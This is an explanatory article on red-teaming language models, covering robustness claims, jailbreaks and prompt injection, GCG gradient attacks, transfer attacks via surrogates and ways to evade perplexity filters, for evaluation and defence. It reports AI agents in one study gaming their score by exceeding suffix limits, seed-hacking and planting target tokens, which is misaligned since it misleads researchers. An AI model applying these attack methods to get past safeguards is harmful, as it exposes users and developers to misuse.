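# Combining gradient-based, transfer, adaptive and human attacks when red-teaming AI models

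## What a robustness claim says, and how the four kinds of attack differ

Red-teaming an AI model means attacking its safeguards to learn whether they would hold against a real attacker. A safeguard is anything meant to stop people from misusing the model. Red-teamers used to report mostly descriptions of weaknesses and how to reach them. Now they often also report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack succeeds under a stated rule. Developers compare these rates to argue that a new model is safer than the last one, and researchers compare them to argue that one attack is better than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the evidence often supports neither conclusion.

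Most attacks used to measure robustness are described as gradient-based, transfer, adaptive or human. Testers have good reasons to use all four on the same model, but those reasons depend on what a tester hopes to establish and on what the names refer to, and the names don't sort attacks neatly.

A developer wants its chat model never to help anyone build a weapon. It has trained the model to refuse such requests and put a warning in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It has also added a classifier, a separate model that checks users' messages and the chat model's replies and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. A user who asks outright gets a refusal. If the same user rewrites the question as dialogue for a thriller and gets a usable answer, that wording is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. Some jailbreaks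 work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works, with little change, on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and draws out detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions.

If a model can read a user's email and act on it, a stranger can send a message with instructions buried in it, and the model may follow them, for example by forwarding private files. Hiding instructions in material a model reads, to turn it against its user's intent, is called prompt injection. The user is usually the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the email case "indirect" prompt injection and reserves "direct" for a user who types instructions meant to override the developer's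 own. It attributes the weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, and compares this flaw to the one behind decades-old attacks on databases.

### The form of the claim

Suppose the developer of the weapons-filter model calls it robust. Spelled out, the claim has this form: no attacker within a given threat model and budget gets forbidden answers more often than some rate. The threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and what they can spend. Write $A$ for the set of all attackers that fit this description, $p(a)$ for the chance that attacker $a$ succeeds on a forbidden request drawn from the domain, and $r$ for the promised rate. Then the claim is

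$$\max_{a \in A} p(a) \le r.$$

The maximum is hard to establish because testers only ever try a few members of $A$. Suppose the developer promises a success rate of at most 1%, and a tester finds a rewording that works on 40 requests out of 100. That one attacker refutes the claim, even if a hundred others failed. Those hundred failures alone could not have proved the claim, since the next attacker might have done better.

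*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) describes the same asymmetry in terms of bounds. An attack gives a lower bound on how badly a model can fail. Only certification, a mathematical guarantee that covers every permitted input, gives an upper bound. Researchers have certified fairly small image classifiers, but most of the methods either did not scale to large datasets or needed a great deal of computing, and language models are far bigger and accept free text. Red-teamers of language models therefore have only lower bounds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of twelve published defences, and concludes that the best a tester can do is try hard to break a defence and fail. The people who decide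 about a release get "only partial or negative assurance", as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) puts it.

Readers can easily mistake a result about one attacker for a result about all of them. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an AI model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models, and reports that GPT‑5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of that attacker's direct prompt injections. This figure is $p(a)$ for a single attacker $a$, which OpenAI had also used in training GPT‑5.6 to resist attack. It shows that the model resists that attacker well, but it doesn't establish the maximum of $p(a)$ over all attackers.

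How much a single successful attack refutes depends on $r$. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one bad input cannot falsify a claim stated as a rate, because the claim already allows for some failures, whereas a single counterexample refutes a certificate that no bad input exists within some distance. Likewise, for the weapons filter, one leaked answer proves little against a promise of 1%, so the tester needs an attack that keeps working. One universal jailbreak is enough to refute a promise that none exists, which is the kind of promise Anthropic's bounty tests.

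Ordinary quality testing measures how often a system fails in everyday use. The developer could sample a million everyday conversations, find that the filter erred in almost none, and still know almost nothing about how it handles attackers, because hardly anyone in that sample was trying to get past it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) shows the limits of random testing with an example. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the results will almost certainly look the same as those for a system that never fails. An attacker searches for the failing input and, after finding it, sends it every time.

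Most figures described as worst-case also contain an average. The usual definition, which Carlini and colleagues write out for image classifiers, takes the worst permitted change to each input and then averages over inputs. In the weapons example, $p(a)$ averages over requests in the same way. A filter that fails on 1% of forbidden requests might fail at random, or it might fail every time on a topic that its training missed and that makes up 1% of those requests. Jung and Szyller tried to measure how much such an average can conceal. They took an image classifier with a standard defence, chose training images close to the boundary between two classes, and mislabelled them before training. They then checked how often a small perturbation restored the original label. With 1% of the training images altered, it did so for 91.10% of those the model had learned wrongly, compared with an ordinary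 attack success rate of 36.82% at the same perturbation size. An outsider could not run this test, because the auditor must choose and mislabel the images before training, and the two rates measure slightly different events. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that an average alone is poor evidence about a model's weakest points.

### What the threat model lets in

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and say every defence should state one. Without it, they argue, a robustness claim tends to be either impossible to falsify or trivially false. For the weapons filter, the attacker's goal might be to get usable instructions, and their capability might be typing into a chat window. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) set similar limits. Their attacker may write any prompt but may not retrain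 the model or write the opening words of its answer. Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains away its refusals has learned something important, but has not refuted a claim about the chat window. Carlini and colleagues say that an attacker can claim to have broken a defence only if the attack stays within the defence's stated threat model.

A developer can exploit this rule by choosing a small threat model. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which presents a defence that transforms prompts before they reach the model, is at least open about its choice. It distinguishes attackers who do not know that a defence exists, attackers who know that some defence is running, and attackers who know the exact rule in use. Its experiments replay fixed attacks, so they measure resistance only to the first kind of attacker, and the paper expressly claims no robustness against the third. Carlini and colleagues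 consider resistance to the first kind a bare minimum. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, which requires the designer to assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The designer may keep a secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

The budget matters more for language models than it did for image classifiers. Researchers who attacked image classifiers could limit the change to each pixel, often to 8/255 of its range. Rando, Zhang and colleagues observe in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have no such limit, because any text might draw out a forbidden answer. Success is also harder to define, because a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets harmful output without discovering anything.

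When a robustness claim doesn't limit the input, the main limit on the attacker is the budget, meaning the queries, computing, money or hours the attacker may use. A larger budget can make an attack much more likely to succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers plenty of computing because they want to know whether a defence works at all, rather than how much computing it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not hard to break in the way that encryption is. A developer who mainly fears impatient amateurs can reasonably make a weaker claim, as long as it includes the limit on hours or dollars.

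Access is the part of the threat model that most limits the choice of method. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- White-box: the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, can watch its internal states, and can compute gradients, the derivatives that show how a small change in the input would change the output.
- Black-box with scores: the attacker can send any input but sees nothing of the inside. Each reply comes with numbers, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word or the filter's confidence that a message is harmful.
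- Black-box with text only: the attacker sees the final answer or the refusal, and nothing else.

The scores in the middle level help an attacker a lot. If a rewording lowers the filter's confidence from 0.98 to 0.91, the attacker knows the change helped, even though both messages were refused. NIST adds a grey-box range for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. The attacker with the least access never queries the target while preparing the attack. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies this case in image models, where the attacker has full access to one or more surrogate models and builds the attack on those.

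A deployed product can also combine levels of access. The chat model in the example might have public weights while its classifier runs on a company's server and returns only yes or no. A failed white-box attack on a language model is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, even though white-box access includes everything a black-box attacker has. Gradients handle discrete words badly, and Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks unreliable enough to recommend methods that work directly on text.

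### Four names, four variables

Each of the four names describes a different aspect of an attack, so one attack can fit more than one of them.

"Gradient-based" describes how the search runs. The attacker uses derivatives to choose which words to change. Alternatives include reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model gets a reward for each success, evolutionary search, and trial and revision. "Human" describes who searches. "Transfer" describes where the attacker developed the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues write $L_0$ for the system on which someone built the attack and $L$ for the system under test, and call the attack direct if the two are the same and a transfer attack if they differ. "Adaptive" describes whether the attacker designed or adjusted the attack to beat the particular safeguard under test.

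Researchers' own classifications show the overlap. Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores them, selects the best and updates the method. Gradients, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human contestants are four ways to run that loop, and they count all four as adaptive. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of white-box knowledge. That fits an attacker who has read the design documents, but it leaves out a person at a chat window who works out what the filter blocks from refusals alone. Xu and colleagues list more than thirty jailbreak methods in a table whose columns include access (where a mark shows whether the attacker also uses a surrogate), feedback from the target, and whether an algorithm or human-designed rules produce the prompt. They then assign each method to a single type by its "dominant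 mechanism". That works for a catalogue, but the columns are more useful for planning a test.

"Adaptive" is the hardest of the four terms to define, because an attack can use feedback from the target without being adaptive. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient attack on language models, uses such feedback at every step, yet Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers who run it unchanged against a new defence. Its generic objective pushes the model towards agreeing and does not account for defences such as a classifier that screens the answer afterwards. Adaptation comes in degrees, from merely reacting to refusals to studying the filter and redesigning the objective around it.

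Experiments on image models support treating transfer and adaptation separately. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) compared attacks built on defended and undefended surrogates. Against undefended targets, the undefended surrogates did better by about 49 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Against defended targets, the defended surrogates did better, though the advantage of even the weakest defended surrogate was under 5 points, and some individual attacks worked better with undefended surrogates. All of these were transfer attacks, but they differed in how well the surrogate matched the target's defences, which is a crude form of adapting the attack to the safeguard.

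A single attack can belong to more than one of the four kinds. Suppose an attacker cannot see inside a company's filter, so they train an imitation of it and run a gradient search whose objective includes fooling the imitation, as *DualBreach* (2025) does. The attack is gradient-based because of how it searches, a transfer attack because the search ran on a stand-in, and adaptive because the attacker built the stand-in to defeat this filter. Using only one of these labels would leave out two facts that matter for interpreting the result. For example, if the attack fails, the filter may be strong, or the imitation may have been poor.

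Suppose a person copies a jailbreak from a forum and pastes it into the chat window. This is a transfer attack with no adaptation, because someone else found the prompt earlier, probably on another model. A careless tally would record it as a human attack because a person sent it, but it is much closer to replaying a stored list of prompts than to an expert's afternoon of work. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) rightly distinguishes a prompt from a fixed set, which never adjusts to the defence, from an attacker who reads the response and revises, and who can therefore learn where the defence fails. If the person reads the refusal and starts to reword the prompt, the attack changes in two ways, because a human is now doing the searching and the prompt is now adapting to the defence.

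The last case is an AI agent that works from human ideas. *AutoPI* (2026) describes an earlier system, GOAT, that gives an attacking language model a short list of named jailbreak techniques and lets it hold the conversation. AutoPI itself starts from a taxonomy of injection techniques and makes the attacks adaptive. Such agents count as machine search because a model does the searching, even though people supplied the techniques. A programme that ran only these agents would not have tried human attackers. The ideas don't always come from people, though. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT‑Red with finding a new class of attack.

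GPT‑Red also carried out one of the more instructive mixed attacks. OpenAI gave it a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office and let it practise on a simulation of that agent. GPT‑Red then applied what it had learned to the live machine and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. The table compares this attack with four others.

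| Attack | How the search runs | Who searches | Where the attack took shape | Fitted to the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, unchanged, on a model with public weights | Gradients | A program | The target itself | No, the objective is generic |
| Gradient search on an imitation of a closed filter (*DualBreach*) | Gradients | A program | A surrogate | Yes |
| Jailbreak pasted from a forum | No search during the test | Its original author, earlier | Usually some other model | No |
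| GPT‑Red against the vending-machine agent (OpenAI) | Trial and revision | An AI model | A simulation of the target | Partly, through a description of the system |
| Specialist rewording prompts against the live weapons filter | Trial and revision | A person | The target itself | Yes |

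## Gradient-based attacks

Researchers first used gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. The attacks worked so well that researchers then applied them to language models, where they are much less predictable.

### From pixels to tokens

An image classifier turns pixel values into a probability for each label. Its loss is a number that rises as the probability of the correct label falls. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and raises the loss by adjusting the pixels. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe with the update rule

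$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The attacker starts near an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. At step $t$, they compute the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to every pixel, keeping the weights $\theta$ fixed, and move each pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted changes, such as those of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel past the limit back to it.

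To test how much PGD's result depends on its starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached similar values in every run, even though the altered images lay far apart. The researchers conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. If so, a failed PGD attack is stronger evidence of robustness than most failed attacks, provided the defence has not made the gradients misleading. According to Nasr and colleagues, algorithms like PGD need little computation and break image defences far more effectively than any human could.

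PGD relies on tiny adjustments to the input, which text does not allow. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only change a token by swapping it for another. The derivative predicts the effect of a tiny adjustment, so its prediction can be badly wrong for a swap. Nasr and colleagues add that a small change of wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. An attacker also can't try every possible string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens.

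### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, gets round this by using the gradient only to suggest token changes. It leaves the forbidden request as it is and appends a suffix, a short string of tokens that the algorithm repeatedly rewrites. The models it originally broke are long out of date, but researchers still build on the algorithm.

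GCG searches for a suffix that minimizes a loss, which it computes against a target output. An attacker cannot specify the whole forbidden answer in advance, and many different answers would do, so GCG targets only the opening, typically "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The theory is that a model that has started to comply will continue. The restatement is needed because, if the target were just "Sure", a suffix that changed the subject and asked for a joke would count as a success.

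Write $x_{1:n}$ for the full input, suffix included, and $x^\star_{n+1:n+H}$ for the $H$ tokens of the target opening. The loss is the negative log-probability of that opening:

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}).$$

If the model gives the opening a probability of 0.001, the loss is about 6.9. At a probability of one half it is about 0.7. Each step of the algorithm then goes as follows, with the settings that Zou and colleagues used:

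1. Write each suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry. This gives a rough forecast for every possible swap at every position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative derivatives, which are the ones that should lower the loss most.
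3. Build 512 candidate suffixes. Each differs from the current suffix in a single token, at a random position, with the new token drawn at random from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and start again.

For a 20-token suffix and a 32,000-token vocabulary, there are 640,000 possible swaps. The algorithm uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then tests a tenth of them. An inaccurate gradient estimate does little harm, because step 4 measures the actual effect of each tested swap.

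Small choices in GCG's design had large effects. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, is nearly the same as GCG, except that it picks one position at each step and tries replacements only there. With the same number of evaluations, GCG got Vicuna-7B, an open model of the time, to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 57% and 3%. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, search over continuous stand-ins for tokens and never produced an exact match on either model.

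Zou and colleagues also searched for universal suffixes by summing the losses over 25 requests, adding each new request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. One such suffix worked on 84 of 100 further requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. This version of the search is more relevant to a developer who has promised that no universal jailbreak exists.

Nasr and colleagues use GCG as their example of an attack that takes a lot of compute. It runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model for one 20-token string. Finding a separate suffix for each of 100 requests would take 25.6 million evaluations. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks on image models. A large developer has the compute for this,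 but a small research group may cut the number of steps, and then its defence may look strong only because the search ended early.

### What the search finds

GCG does not require text to make sense, so it can find inputs that people would not think of writing. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured this on a classifier with public weights that labels model outputs as harmful or harmless. Gao took harmful texts that the classifier had labelled correctly and surrounded them with innocent wording, for example by presenting them as dialogue from a novel or putting a refusal in front. At least one of four such wrappers changed the label for only 3.4% of the texts. Gao also used GCG to add a 20-token suffix to 30 texts, leaving the texts themselves unchanged. This changed the label for 21 of them, although each search had only 50 steps of 32 candidates, or 1,600 evaluations.

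Four stock wrappers are a poor substitute for a skilled person with an afternoon to spend, so the gap between human and gradient-based attacks is probably smaller than the gap between 3.4% and 70%. The result still shows that a classifier can seem robust to rewording yet fail under small changes that nobody would try by hand.

The developer of the weapons filter has the weights of both its chat model and its classifier, so it can run GCG on either. Most attackers don't have these weights, but they can prepare strings on another model that may also work on the developer's. The developer's test is therefore harsher than most real attacks, which helps it find failures before anyone else does.

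If the weights are public, attackers can run the search too. Jain and colleagues doubt that this matters much for chat models, because someone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Retraining doesn't help with prompt injection, because the attacker can download the model a victim uses but can't retrain the victim's copy. A string that works on the download is therefore useful against the victim. A company that screens messages with a publicly available filter is exposed in the same way.

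### Why a failed search says little

Nasr and colleagues used a gradient attack against robust prompt optimization (RPO), a defence that adds protective text to the model's prompt and uses gradients to tune that text against known attacks. The attack succeeded on 96% of requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 98% for a reinforcement-learning attack. In the same paper, they call current gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable".

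The two statements are compatible. A 96% success rate refutes RPO's claim to robustness, but RPO was the only one of the twelve defences they attacked with gradients. They also ran GCG essentially as published, with the generic objective they criticise other researchers for using. That objective probably sufficed because RPO only adds words to the prompt, so there was no separate filter to evade. The result is therefore little guide to how well GCG would have worked against the other eleven.

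Published success rates for GCG vary widely even on a single model. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists rates between 23.7% and 88% from five papers for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench, the benchmark that Zou and colleagues built. It attributes the spread mainly to the algorithm's randomness, but some may also come from differences in what each group measured. The 88% is Zou and colleagues' rate for one universal suffix on the 25 requests used to find it, and the same table in their paper gives 56% for suffixes optimised on one request at a time.

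The main practical difference between GCG and PGD is that a failed GCG attack is harder to interpret. When PGD fails on an image model, many restarts ending at the same loss suggest that there was little more to find. If GCG fails on a language model, the tester usually cannot tell whether the model is robust to the attack or the search got stuck. Trying a better optimiser is one way to check.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

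Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of variations on GCG. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents tried to write better algorithms for finding attack strings. Each agent, in most runs Claude Opus 4.6, received the code and results of 33 earlier methods and a script that scored new ones. Without human help, it repeatedly read the results, wrote a new optimiser and ran it on a cluster. The agents tried to lower the same kind of loss as GCG, within fixed limits on suffix length and compute (measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs).

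The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that judges whether a message is safe under a given safety policy. The loss rewarded suffixes that made the model skip its reasoning and return a "safe" verdict. The agent developed its methods on a single harmful query. The researchers then ran each method from scratch on 40 other queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of them, while the best methods from two independent agent runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

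The losses may explain this result. The best earlier method reduced the loss to 0.02 on the development query but averaged 0.91 on the other queries. The agent's best method fitted the development query less closely, with a loss of 0.13, but averaged 0.23 on the others. The 80% figure covers only the filter's verdicts, and an attacker would still need the chat model behind the filter to answer.

In the second experiment, the researchers wanted optimisers that would work on any model. They had the agents force models to output ten random tokens, a task with no meaning to exploit, and switched between three small models whenever progress stalled. For comparison, they tuned 25 earlier methods with Optuna, an automatic tuning tool, using 100 trials per method. Claude's sixth attempt beat the best of these trials, and its eighty-second reached a loss ten times lower.

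On new random targets, that eighty-second version had an average loss of 1.85 across five models, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2-7B, however, its loss was 4.49, worse than tuned GCG's 3.05, so a tester who replaced the old methods with the new one would get weaker results on that model.

The researchers then tested these general-purpose optimisers on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to ignore instructions hidden in data. The attack had to make the model print one particular word instead of doing the user's task. On 50 test cases, the best optimisers from Claude and from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, succeeded every time, while the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. No agent had worked on this model or on prompt injection before. The algorithms searched for new strings using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients,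 so this differs from a transfer attack because only the algorithms carried over.

Printing one word is a modest goal, and the injected text already contained a plain instruction to print it. The researchers also fed token IDs directly to the model. Some of the strings might become different tokens when converted to text and tokenized again, so an attacker who can only send text might not be able to deliver them. The 100% result therefore shows the model's weakness more than it predicts what would happen to a deployed product.

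The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and an internet connection, and 0.12 when it had the full library. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. Most of the gains came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Claude and Kimi independently arrived at the same combination. The few new ideas were mostly ways to get the loss falling again after it stalled, such as replacing some tokens at random.

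The agents also gamed the score. Late in one run against the safeguard model, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit, trying random seeds until one scored well, and starting each search from the previous best answer. The development loss fell sharply, but the methods did no better on new queries. GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could place the target tokens in the starting suffix, and the researchers told it to stop. Anyone who automates attack development needs test cases that the agent cannot see.

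*Claudini* argues that a new defence should at least survive attacks of this kind before anyone believes its robustness claim. This is a reasonable demand of a developer who holds the weights, because each run used five data-centre graphics processors and an ordinary subscription costing at most $200. Weaker tests can also mislead. In the safeguard results, a tester who stopped at the best published method would have missed about two fifths of the successes that the agent's method found.

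Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, held their own defence to this standard. The defence adds small trained gates to a model's attention mechanism, which reduce the influence of untrusted text on what the model does. They had GPT-5.6 Sol spend 50 rounds adapting the best attack from *Claudini* to these gates, then ran the result on two benchmarks of prompt injection against AI agents, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The attack still reached a 50% success rate on both, but needed more computing to get there:

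| Benchmark | FLOPs to reach 50%, undefended model or older defence | FLOPs to reach 50%, with attention gates |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $2.2$–$2.3 \times 10^{16}$ | about $6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| InjecAgent | $8.5$–$9.5 \times 10^{15}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{16}$ |

A price is a more informative measure of robustness than a single success rate, because the reader can compare it with a real attacker's budget. The gates roughly tripled the price, which would stop almost no one who could afford the original attack. The defence would have looked much stronger without the gradient test, since a reinforcement-learning attacker never exceeded a 10% success rate on the same InjecAgent goals.

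### Filters for unnatural text

GCG strings tend to be gibberish, and a developer can block gibberish. If a cheap filter stops every such string before it reaches the model, testing with gradients might seem a waste of computing. The usual filter measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text surprising. For a text $X$ of $|X|$ tokens,

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X) = -\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}).$$

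Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so that all of those requests passed. Across five models, at most 1% of prompts with GCG suffixes got through. They then let the attacker adapt by adding perplexity to the loss, with a weight $\alpha$ to balance the two aims:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}.$$

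GCG could not satisfy both objectives. As $\alpha$ rose, the attack soon did no better than sending the request without a suffix. An image attack would have handled a combined objective like this easily. However, a stricter version of the filter, which checks the text in short stretches, also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Jain and colleagues call that rate untenable for a filter that rejects whatever it flags.

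Later evidence supports the objection for plain GCG. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) tested a perplexity filter together with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens for harmful content, and GCG's success rate fell to 1% or less. Suffixes that read more like ordinary instructions still succeeded about 17% of the time against the combined defenses.

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) adapted GCG in a better way. They let it sample only swaps that would pass the filter, instead of adding a term to the loss. Averaged over ten models, it succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 28% without any filter. PAIR, in which a language model writes fluent jailbreaks, succeeded 13% of the time, and a random search that needs no gradients succeeded 82% of the time. The experiment therefore gives more reason not to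 rely on filters than it gives to rely on GCG.

Their filter was also more lenient. It judged text by how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in a trillion-token collection, and they set it to let through 99.9% of ordinary text. This barely slowed the adapted attack. The strict filter stopped the attack but also blocked one user in ten. The two groups adapted GCG differently, so the filters alone may not explain the different results. Still, a developer who cannot turn away a tenth of its customers has to loosen the filter, which leaves an adapted search more strings to choose from.

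Gradient methods are also becoming less dependent on gibberish. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) uses a text-generating diffusion model to guide the white-box search, and reports high success rates with readable suffixes. Some of the strings that the agents' optimisers found against Meta-SecAlign contain recognisable English instructions, but those against GPT-OSS-Safeguard are mostly unreadable mixtures of several scripts. The researchers had removed every component that favours fluent text, so these runs do not measure how many of the attacks would get past a filter.

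A perplexity filter does not stop jailbreaks that work through their meaning. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran one on 3,000 records of such attacks at five thresholds. It flagged none of them, and 346 successful jailbreaks got through. A developer who tested a filtered product only with plain GCG would record a success rate near zero and would learn mostly that the filter recognises GCG. To learn more from gradients, the developer has to build the filter into the search, as Boreiko and colleagues did, and also run the search on the chat model alone, in case an attacker finds another way past the filter.

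## Transfer attacks and fixed test sets

An attacker who lacks a model's weights can run a gradient search on a surrogate model they control and send the result to the target. Transfer attacks are also useful to developers testing their own models, because they can reveal that a white-box test has gone wrong.

### Building an attack on surrogates

The attacker first chooses surrogates, usually open-weight models that resemble the target. Because an input fitted to a single model may exploit a quirk that no other model has, they then search for one input that works on all the surrogates. Finally, they send that input to the target unchanged.

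Write $s$ for a suffix, $x^{(j)}$ for the $j$-th of $N$ forbidden requests, and $\mathcal{L}_m$ for GCG's loss on surrogate $m$. The attacker looks for

$$s^\star = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}_m\!\left(x^{(j)} \,\|\, s\right),$$

where $\|$ means that the suffix follows the request. The sum favours suffixes that work everywhere. Raising one surrogate's probability of the compliant opening from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the total by about 2.3, while raising another's from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers it by only about 0.6.

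Zou and colleagues minimised this sum over 25 requests and two sizes of Vicuna. Both sizes share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so the researchers could add the two models' gradients. They built another suffix on Vicuna and a second open model, Guanaco, and then tried the suffixes on 388 new requests to the closed models of 2023. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded.

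| What the attacker sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Best suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Several suffixes in turn, until one worked | 86.6 | 46.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Transfer to the closed models improved during the first half of the 500-step search and then declined, even though the loss on the surrogates did not rise. The suffix had begun to overfit the surrogates. A tester who keeps only the suffix with the lowest loss may therefore understate how well the attack transfers.

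These results still shape how people talk about transfer. In September 2026, CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described its interview with Matt Fredrikson, who heads the red-teaming company Gray Swan AI, as covering jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". This most likely refers to the paper by Zou and colleagues, which Fredrikson co-wrote. If so, the frontier systems were those in the table, which are now several generations old.

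### Why attacks carry over

Zou and colleagues suspected that their suffixes worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same explanation for a similar result. Its suffixes succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-3.5 when built on Vicuna alone, and less often when built on Vicuna and Guanaco together. But in the table above, adding Guanaco raised the rate on GPT-3.5, so this comparison is weak evidence for the explanation. Zou and colleagues proposed a better test: train imitations of other models and see whether attacks on the originals improve.

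Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, took three pairs of open models and trained one model in each pair (the student) on the other's (the target's) answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They sent the target no harmful requests for this training, and they mixed in the student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. Afterward, jailbreaks that worked strongly on the student succeeded on the target more often than before, whether they came from a stock collection or were new GCG suffixes built on the student.

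This is the strongest evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers changed the student's training and then saw transfer rise. It also suggests a risk for developers of closed models, because an attacker could build a better surrogate by asking the target only ordinary questions, which a filter for harmful requests isn't designed to block.

Another explanation is that separately trained models come to rely on the same features of their inputs, so an input that exploits one of those features fools them all. Researchers first proposed this for image classifiers. Angell and colleagues looked for something similar in language models by comparing how two models represent the same 10,000 harmless prompts internally. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly, and recorded these links as a graph $G$. The similarity of models $f$ and $f'$ is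 then the share of links they have in common:

$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}.$$

If two models agree on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. The researchers computed this score for every pair among 20 open models and checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was never poor for very similar models, but it was also good for some dissimilar ones. Similar models often share a developer and training data, so this comparison alone cannot show that the representations are the cause. The student experiment helps address this problem, since training on the target's answers also raised similarity, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42.

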